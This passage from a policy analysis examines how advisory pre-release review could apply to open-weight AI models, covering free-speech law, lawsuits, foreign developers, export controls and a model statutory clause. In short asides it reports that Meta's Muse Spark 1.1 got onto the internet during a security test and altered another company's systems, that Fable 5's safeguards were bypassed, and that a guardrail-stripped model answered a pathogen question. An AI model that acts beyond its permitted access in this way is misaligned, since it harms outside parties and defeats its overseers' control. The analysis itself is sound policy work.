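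If an official calls Heron's developer on 5 May and says that publishing in two days would be a mistake, that is persuasion. If the official adds that the Commerce Department may take another look at the company's export licences, the call starts to resemble the conversation with Lloyd's. The department's letter to Anthropic, by contrast, was a formal order under a claimed legal power, so a challenge would depend mainly on whether that power exists.

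*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes it hard for anyone but the direct target to sue. Two states and five social media users said that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs couldn't show that officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused particular removals or were likely to cause more of their posts to be removed.

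A customer who sued because they couldn't get GPT-5.6 in June would face the same obstacle. The White House says the decision was OpenAI's alone, and the delay ended before a court could have heard the case. The customer would have one advantage over the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, because OpenAI said publicly that it limited the preview at the government's request. OpenAI could sue more easily but has less reason to, since it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

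### Whether weights are protected speech

The law on informal pressure helps Heron's developer only if publishing weights counts as speech. The closest court cases are about encryption. In *Bernstein*, a mathematician challenged a rule that required a licence before he could publish his encryption program. A trial court and then an appeals panel sided with him, and the panel treated source code as expression because programmers use it to communicate ideas. But the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a binding decision.

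Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&amp;D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. People can read an algorithm and learn from it, whereas weights are billions of numbers that mainly tell a computer what to do. This makes weights more like object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the panel's opinion did not clearly protect.

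The other side has reasonable arguments. Researchers publish weights so that others can study and criticise them, and the developer's training choices shape the model's output. Preston Byrne, whom thezvi quotes, goes further, arguing that controlling how people use language models regulates the users' own expression. Thezvi doubts that courts would accept this, and predicts that if they did forbid limits on use, the government would restrict training instead.

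Winning on this point might not free Heron's developer from review. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban targeted what the program did. Mark and Scher expect that courts would accept a licensing law for models even if the First Amendment applied, as long as Congress passed the law and it included proper procedures. Older film censorship cases require a quick decision and prompt court review. An unpublished framework and a phone call provide neither, so informal pressure may be easier to challenge than an open licensing law.

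### The lawsuits so far

The first challenge to the June order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers. It sued in Washington on 23 June because its Canadian developers had lost access. 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, claiming that the harm threatened its survival. Anthropic was not a party to the suit and had thanked the administration for working with it on the dispute.

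According to Rasser, Legion argued that no statute gave the Commerce Department this power, and that Congress must clearly authorize an agency to decide a question of such importance. The second argument was central to the case in which the Supreme Court had struck down the president's emergency tariffs in February. Legion also cited a law that exempts "informational materials" from emergency economic controls. A ruling that models are such materials would help open-weight developers too, but only against orders based on those emergency powers.

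The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed the immediate need for an injunction. Even if Heron's developer has a strong case, a court may not rule before the release date. The developer would then have to wait for a ruling or publish at its own risk.

Anthropic has fought a different penalty in court, the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models. A federal judge in California appeared to doubt that the label reflected a real threat rather than retaliation for public criticism, according to Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label*. But a divided appeals panel in Washington allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company has asked the court to reconsider,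 arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

This dispute could affect open-weight developers whether or not courts treat publishing weights as speech. A company's public criticism of the government is plainly speech, so Heron's developer could claim retaliation if it lost contracts for criticising a review. If it lost them only for publishing Heron on time, it would first have to persuade a court that publishing the weights was also speech.

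## Should open-weight developers be included, and can foreign ones be reached?

Open-weight models probably need review before release more than hosted ones do, because nobody can correct them afterwards. But a US review would delay only the developers that US officials can reach, and several of the most capable open-weight models of 2026 came from China. The public debate has mostly been about banning open weights, and much of it is barely relevant to a delay of a few weeks.

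### What each side wants

The launch of Kimi K3 led to the dispute. According to MacCarthy, some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, answered with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and a few closed providers would become single points of failure. They also oppose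 "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas.

Google and OpenAI signed too, which left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his 27 July reply, published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wants mandatory testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones from start-ups and universities. He thinks the tests should determine whether open models are riskier.

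MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also calls a ban a terrible idea, but thinks the industry campaign went too far by helping to exempt open models from review. His main example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should excuse the model from the same tests.

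The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, again argued the industry's side in December. It said that industries across the economy benefit from open-weight models, partly through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

All of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

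None of them has said much about a consultation window. MacCarthy wants a mandatory review and a ban on models that fail it, which would amount to licensing. Amodei doesn't say in his reply what should happen to a model that fails, but in June he had called for a power to block dangerous models. The letter's phrase "premature restrictions" could cover a short delay, but the signatories don't discuss one.

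### Arguments that work against a ban but not a delay

Heron reaches the public 60 days after its developer notifies the government. The table lists common arguments against a ban and how well each one works against that wait.

| Argument against a ban | Force against a 60-day wait |
|---|---|
| Open weights lower costs and spread AI through the economy | Weak, because the savings only start later |
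| Customers keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one provider | Weak, for the same reason |
| Defenders need models as good as the attackers' | Mixed, because Heron's partners gain and other defenders wait |
| Outside researchers find a model's weaknesses | Weak if some of them take part in the review |
| Users will turn to foreign models | Depends on what rivals release in the meantime |
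| Foreign developers can ignore the rule | As strong as against a ban |

Another objection is that reviewing open weights is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy mentions a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation.

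That reply is only partly convincing, because the provider of a closed model may notice the fine-tuning and stop it. A better reply is that testers can simulate tampering to measure what the model can do without safeguards, and defenders can prepare for those capabilities.

### Why open weights need the time more

Suppose testers have 30 days with a model but need 45 to discover that a fine-tuned version can attack water pumps. If the model is hosted and launches on day 31, its provider can add a filter or withdraw it on day 45, after two weeks of exposure. If the developer publishes the weights on day 31, it can't fix or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded by day 45. The last days of testing before release are therefore worth more for open-weight models. The US framework reportedly reverses this priority by reviewing hosted models and exempting open-weight ones.

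The best defence of the exemption is that open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so officials may have examined a new ability in a closed model before an open-weight model gains it. Kimi K3 fits this argument because official tests placed it well behind the leading closed models.

But this is a reason to exempt weaker models, whether open or closed. A capability threshold, as Amodei proposes, could exclude Kimi K3 and still cover a later open model that had caught up. The gap can close quickly. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of tasks and its successor K3.1 Pro, launched 99 days later, solved 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot says the newer model is still behind the best closed ones.

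In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel also want conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. They object that developers alone now decide whether a model is safe to publish, with no shared standard.

### The cost of waiting when rivals don't

Özcan and colleagues also describe how OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests, including fine-tuning the model to carry out malicious tasks. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models and released it. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. OpenAI's caution produced useful evidence about its own model but did not constrain the other developers.

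A developer could also lose users during a long delay. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro 100 days after those of Kimi K3, so a 60-day wait would take up more than half the time between two of a rival's releases. A company choosing a model in those weeks might build its product on Moonshot's and have little reason to switch later. An article in Just Security warns that shutting down American open-weight development would shift the world's use of open models towards Chinese ones. A delay would have a similar but smaller effect, though nobody knows how many users a developer would lose in a few weeks.

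Developers accept delays when it suits them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares five releases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing the model, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights after 11 days. The weights for Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out on the day each model was announced. Moonshot could sell hosted access to Kimi K3 before it published the weights, so the delay hurt it less than it would hurt a developer that only publishes weights.

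If a developer already plans such a gap, using it as a review window is appealing because a review of the same length adds no delay.

### Whether Moonshot's gaps gave defenders a head start

Moonshot has now offered hosted access to two models before publishing their weights. It opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights, a technical report and supporting software on 27 July, according to Caixin Global (2026). In between, developers had only hosted access (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Hosted access to K3.1 Pro began on 23 October, when Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot released them on 4 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day.

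Defenders have a head start only if they can use something that attackers can't. Anyone could sign up for Kimi K3, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits, so defenders had no head start over attackers willing to use it on Moonshot's servers.

Some attackers would still have waited for the weights, either because Moonshot could monitor them or because they needed to modify the model. Against these attackers, a defender who began work on 16 July had 11 days. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the defender would have had about a 7% chance of finishing repairs before the weights were released or a substitute arrived, whichever came first. With K3.1 Pro's 12 days, the chance is about 8%.

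Many defenders would not have started on the first day, because they would have had to send their code to a Chinese company's servers. A bank that insists on running the model itself could start no sooner than attackers could, and only if it had enough computing power.

A developer could make the hosted gap more useful by blocking hacking tasks for the public while giving vetted defenders the full model. Z.ai reportedly restricted GLM-5.3's exploit features in this way. If Heron's developer did the same from 9 April, ordinary customers could start using the model four weeks early and the partners would keep much of their advantage. But the filter would have to hold for 28 days, and Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its release.

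### What officials tested, and when

The British and American testing institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after hosted access began and four days before the weights came out. The results UK AISI and CAISI reported put it between the best earlier open-weight model and the leading closed ones:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
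| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

The testers switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the comparison is with models that would do more than the public versions. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is uncertain because it is based only on ExploitBench. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, so even the one complete attack is evidence only about small, weakly defended systems.

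The timing was better than in earlier cases. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after its weights came out. CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, the month its weights came out.

Even so, the assessment of Kimi K3 before its release was only partial. AISI had said it would compare the model with others on its usual basis only once the weights were public (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Four days also left little time to act on the results, and Moonshot published on schedule.

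The assessment mentions no agreement with Moonshot. Officials can test a foreign model to some extent whenever its developer offers it to the public, even without legal power over the company. But they can't tamper with the weights or ask for more time.

As a precaution of its own, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, so as not to push the limits of what freely available models can do. The released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's exploit test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on the full data. Customers could run public benchmarks through the hosted service before the weights came out, so Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, goes too far in objecting that nobody outside the company could check its figures until then. But outsiders still can't check the 90.5% figure, because Moonshot released only the model trained on the reduced data.

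The cuts probably added little protection. They lowered the score by less than 10 points in a model that had gained almost 50 over its predecessor. Moonshot also reported that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so an attacker could use that instead. But a Chinese company chose to make its model worse at hacking for safety, which suggests that developers outside the reach of US law can still be persuaded.

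### Reaching foreign weights through hosts and clouds

A US order can't stop Moonshot from publishing a model, but it can affect the companies that distribute and run it. MacCarthy says a US ban could reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nvidia lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 in its model catalogue. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* says hosts matter to Chinese developers because the developers are short of computing power. Once the weights are public, outside companies can run the model on their own machines and in effect become part of its distribution system.

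This leverage is greater for larger models. Few people can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters at home, so many users depend on a cloud company. MacCarthy argues that a ban on dangerous models would drive them underground and make them unattractive to ordinary companies, even if some people still found copies.

Casual misusers might well give up, but a foreign intelligence service would not, and it doesn't need American cloud services or chips. TechNode reports that Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on its own systems.

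Imposing a short delay on hosts would also work poorly. If the US had told American hosts to wait 30 days before offering Kimi K3, the weights would still have been available abroad from 27 July, while American defenders who rely on those hosts would have waited until late August. The order would have delayed the people it was meant to protect more than it delayed capable attackers. Having hosts block a model that officials have found to be dangerous can be useful, but making them wait doesn't give defenders access before the weights are published.

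### Export rules and sanctions

US export rules mainly control what leaves the country, and a Chinese company that publishes its own weights from China isn't exporting them from the US. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints.

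The most obvious way to constrain foreign models is to restrict access to advanced chips. Amodei wants to stop selling them to China and to crack down on smuggling, because Chinese companies can't train more powerful models than American ones without them. This could delay a dangerous model by slowing its training. But *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that chip controls can't stop a laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. The controls give defenders more time, but not a release date to plan around or early access to the model.

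Controls on open models would be harder to reconcile with openness. Another article in Just Security points out that developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access, and that export controls do little about misuse at home. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. When users download the weights, however, there may be no such firm.

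Sanctions are a blunter tool. Lawfare reports discussion of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions are "on the table". Such a threat could matter to Moonshot, which sells hosted access as well as publishing weights. MacCarthy would use market access more constructively, by making compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling any model in the US. A developer that cared about American customers might then submit its model for testing, but one that only wanted to spread its weights could ignore the condition.

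### Chinese rules and talks with the US

China doesn't appear to require a review window before open-weight releases. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* describes the main rules, the 2023 Interim Measures, which apply to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. These companies have duties on content, data, privacy and incidents. Services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures don't cover research or internal use.

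A company such as Moonshot may therefore need official clearance for its Chinese chatbot, but that clearance covers a service the authorities can monitor. The rules give China no power to recall copies of a model held abroad. Chinese policy also encourages open releases. A 2025 government plan calls for cross-border open-source communities, and the paper treats Kimi K3's release as an example of that policy.

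Any delay that bound both US and Chinese developers would need an agreement between the two governments. MacCarthy wrote in August that US-China talks on AI safety were due to begin in September and would be a good place to start. He points out that the two governments already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres. Amodei likewise says testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government's support. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

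The notice period in such an agreement would be easy to check. If both countries promised that their developers would give 30 days' notice before publishing the weights of a highly capable model, each could see whether the weights had appeared early. Testing would be harder to agree on. Neither government would want to give a rival's security services an unreleased model that finds software flaws, since both have uses for unpatched flaws. Each country could instead test its own developers' models and share only warnings, but then each would have to trust the other's tests.

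An agreement on publication would also not cover models that a government keeps for itself. Amodei worries most about such a model, a powerful one that an authoritarian state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

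## How could a rule keep review advisory?

A rule can keep review advisory if it sets the end date in advance, lets the developer release the model regardless of what the reviewers conclude, and stops officials from punishing a company that disagrees. No known US bill from 2026 combines these features. Most of the drafting has focused on the power to stop a model, and one bill announced after the November elections would require a licence.

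### The threshold and the clock

A public threshold lets a developer check whether the rule covers its model without asking officials, but any threshold will wrongly include or exclude some models. The U.S. House of Representatives' July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations for companies that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Heron took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, so only Anthropic's threshold could cover it.

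Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, so the Act could miss a growing number of dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

The clock should start when the agency has the notice and access to the model, and nobody should be able to restart it. Otherwise the agency can delay a release by asking for another test. Foreign investment reviews have this weakness, because companies often withdraw and refile when officials need more time. If Heron's 30-day test restarted on 1 April, the earliest publication date would move from 9 April to 1 May.

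A developer can use up part of a fixed review period by sending an incomplete notice or a weaker version of the model. To prevent this, the rule can give the agency one chance to name missing items and can require a new notice for a substantially more capable version.

Officials shouldn't be able to end the review early either. Early clearance would be a valuable favour, and developers would have a reason to please whoever could grant it. The drawback is that harmless models also wait 30 days.

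### Silence and written advice

Under release by default, the developer can publish if the review period ends without an answer, much as software flaws become public when a disclosure deadline passes. An overloaded or reluctant agency therefore can't block a model by doing nothing.

OpenAI proposed something similar in June. As Khan (2026) describes the proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, CAISI would have to evaluate leading models before release but could not block them, and developers could release their models if it missed its deadline. Khan objects that such a requirement would be effective only if CAISI could keep up with every release. According to Rasser, CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, while a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year by one estimate.

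The agency should give its advice in writing, with specific reasons, so that the developer can answer it and a court can review it more easily. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* suggests what the advice could contain besides each group's access to substitutes. Reviewers would estimate how much capability publication would give each group by a stated date, count the people who would gain access, and measure separately how far the default safeguards deter misuse and hinder legitimate work. Officials might then replace an expression of "concern" about Heron with a claim others could check, such as that it would give criminals an attack on water pumps six months before they could get one elsewhere.

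Written advice takes testers time to prepare, and some of it has to stay secret until software makers fix the flaws it describes. A rule could ease the fear of lawsuits by stating that releasing a model against advice doesn't by itself prove negligence, while still letting a court consider what the developer knew.

### Keeping reviewers away from sanctions

The agency that advises on models should have no control over export licences, government contracts or investigations. Otherwise developers will wonder whether disagreeing with its advice could hurt them, even if nobody makes a threat. Rasser treats evaluating a model and acting on the result as separate problems, although the agency he proposes would do both. He would protect it from political and industry pressure with fixed, staggered terms for its leaders and funding from Congress instead of industry fees.

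The FRONTIER Act separates review from emergency powers only within the Commerce Department. A new under secretary would write the rules and receive reports, while the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also runs export controls, would issue emergency orders. If the two jobs were fully separate, the officials who can stop a dangerous model might learn of it late, so reviewers would need a way to refer the most serious cases to them.

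A ban on retaliation deals with punishment after publication. Suppose Heron's developer publishes against advice and loses a government contract a month later. Officials can cite price or performance, and the company will struggle to prove that they were retaliating. The rule could require an agency that ends a contract within a year of publication to show that it would have done so anyway. This would sometimes protect companies that deserved to lose their contracts, and could make officials slower to act on real violations.

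The FRONTIER Act offers a narrower protection. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue over any other restriction imposed on that ground. The clause might have helped Anthropic in June, but officials could avoid it by citing a lesser danger. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override for any restriction on a model, including an open-weight one, whatever legal authority officials use.

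Employees who hear an official make a threat could be important witnesses. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July bill dropped the whistleblower protections that were in an earlier draft.

### Statistics and courts

Published statistics would make it harder for an advisory review to become a licensing requirement without anyone noticing. The agency should report how many notices it received, how often it objected or missed the deadline, and how long developers waited beyond day 30. The most useful figure would be the number of developers that published despite an objection, along with any official action against them in the following year. If no developer publishes after an objection, the advice may be persuasive or developers may be afraid to ignore it, so the figures would be a reason to investigate but not proof of pressure. Because there would be only a few models a year,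 the figures could also reveal a developer's plans unless the agency waits until after release to publish them.

Court review makes the other protections enforceable, but only if it is fast. A developer should be able to get a ruling within days on whether the consultation window has closed or an agency is punishing it. The drawback is that judges have to decide technical disputes quickly, sometimes on evidence they can't make public.

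### When the review finds something grave

Suppose testers find that Heron could help someone kill thousands of people. If the law gives nobody the power to stop publication, officials will probably improvise, as they did with export controls in June. But developers may treat all the reviewers' advice as a threat if the reviewers hold that power. To keep review advisory, a rule therefore needs to give someone other than the reviewers an emergency power limited to extreme dangers. Even then, developers will give the reviewers' advice some extra weight because an order is possible.

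The FRONTIER Act and a draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published on 16 October, both count a risk as extreme only if it is imminent and involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft also requires the risk to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

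The two bills differ on who decides first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The developer has ten days to request a hearing within the department, which then has 30 days to decide. Courts can't review the order until the Secretary replaces it with a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the provisional order lapses, no court may ever examine its factual basis. If the law covered a model of Heron's size, an order served on its developer on 6 May could hold back the weights until 20 June without such review.

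Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court before it can block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of not restricting the model. Hashim argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

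The draft is also more cautious than *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Anthropic called in June for a power to block dangerous models. Khan describes the June plan as a testing system in which the government could block or reverse deployments that failed the tests. Anthropic says the draft represents the same proposals. After the criticism, the company promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

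Both procedures have a serious flaw for open weights: a court may not rule before publication, and 45 days without ordinary court review is long enough to work as a veto. A compromise based on Rasser's 72-hour emergency review would let an official hold the weights for 72 hours and let only a judge extend the hold. Three days is short for evaluating an unfamiliar model, but the reviewers would already have had Heron for weeks and would need to verify only one specific danger.

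### How the bills compare

The table also covers the other July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which deals with shutdown orders.

| Question | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| When can the government act? | Imminent catastrophic risk | After an incident | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides? | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal court |
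| What if officials don't act in time? | The order lapses | The developer's request for reconsideration fails | The model stays available |
| When can a court review the facts? | After a final order | After the order, which stays in force | Before any order |
| Where do the reasons go? | To the developer and Congress; final orders are also published | To Congress | To the court, in a detailed petition |

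The AI Kill Switch Act would do little about open weights. It requires companies that offer models through a hosted service or similar channel to be able to shut those models down. Its initial definition excludes developers that only publish weights, although officials could change the definition by rule. Waiting for an incident before acting also makes sense only if someone can still shut the model down.

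The FRONTIER Act deals with open weights more directly. Publishing the weights of a hosted model can count as a "substantial modification". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says developers would have to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a substantially modified model. This would remove much of the doubt that the EU's Code of Practice leaves about models that start out hosted. But the report could appear on the same day as the weights, leaving defenders no time to prepare.

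Neither July bill sets a notice period before publication. OpenAI's blueprint comes closest to a compulsory consultation window, but it is a company's proposal, not a bill.

### Where the bills stood after the elections

Both July bills entered the House on the 23rd. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act's referral to two committees. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Those talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

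The proposals became stricter after Democrats won control of Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three as of 4 December:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block releases.
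- A revised FRONTIER Act would also let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Only the SAFE draft has sponsors from both parties. Its emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, none of the three would override stronger state laws.

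Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported in December that AI bills were still in committee. When a new Congress convenes in January, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed. Meanwhile, the executive branch continues to set its own terms. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

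### A model clause for open weights

The following clause would make the 30-day wait compulsory and leave the decision to publish with the developer.

1. Before publishing the weights of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a developer must notify the Review Office and let it test and fine-tune the model.
2. Day 1 is the day the Office receives the notice and access. If the Office names missing items within three days, day 1 moves to the day the developer supplies them. The Office may do this once. Nobody may otherwise pause, shorten, extend or restart the period.
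3. The Office may give written advice with reasons. Neither its advice nor its silence approves or forbids publication.
4. The developer may publish from day 31. Publishing against advice is not by itself proof of negligence.
5. The Office has no power over contracts, licences or penalties. Any agency that acts against the developer within a year of publication must show that it would have done so anyway.
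6. The Office may refer evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk to a separate emergency authority, which may delay publication once, for 72 hours. Only a court may extend the delay, for up to 30 days at a time and on current evidence.
7. After publication, the Office must release its advice, with necessary redactions, and record the case in its annual statistics. A court must rule within five days on a developer's complaint that an agency has broken this clause.

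Suppose Heron's developer delivers the notice and access on 10 March, and the Office says nothing. Day 30 is 8 April, so the developer may publish on 9 April. It can't advertise Heron as approved, and it remains responsible for its own tests. If an official calls on 8 April to ask for another week, the developer can refuse, and the deadline stays the same. The annual statistics will show that the Office gave no advice. But if Heron poses a danger the developer missed, the public may learn of it from an attack. The developer can still give defenders their planned 28 days and publish on 7 May, although the clause doesn't require it.

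Suppose the Office objects on 7 April, day 29. It writes that a fine-tuned Heron can attack a pump controller used by many water utilities, and that the manufacturer expects to have a patch on 21 April. If the developer finds this convincing, it can add the manufacturer to its early-access partners and keep to the 7 May release date, which leaves utilities 16 days to install the patch. If the developer disagrees, it can publish on 9 April, and the Office can't ask for a second review.

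The Office could refer the case to the emergency authority, but a flaw that would damage only a few pumps wouldn't meet the standard. If the evidence suggests that an attack could poison a city's water, the authority could order a delay on the morning of 8 April. A judge would then have until the morning of 11 April to extend it. Without an extension, the developer could publish that day, two days later than the clause would otherwise have allowed.
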